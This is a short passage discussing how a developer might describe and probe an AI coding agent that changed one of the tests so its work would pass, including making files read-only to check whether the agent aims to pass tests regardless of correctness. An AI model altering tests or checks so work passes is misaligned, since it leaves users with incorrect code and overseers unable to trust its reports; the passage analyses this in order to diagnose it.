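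It also omits any claim about what the agent was trying to achieve. "Determined to finish" does include one, which, if true, would help the developer predict what the agent would do on other tasks. The developer could keep the idea as a hypothesis, such as that the agent aims to make the tests pass whether or not the function is correct. Making the files read-only would help test this, since an agent with that aim should then try another way to pass the tests before it reports the contradiction.

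The developer could have answered his casual question on Monday morning by saying, "It changed one of the tests, so don't accept anything until I've fixed that." He would have known what to do, and this is hardly longer than her actual answer. She didn't need to give him a table, which nobody would read in reply to a question like that.
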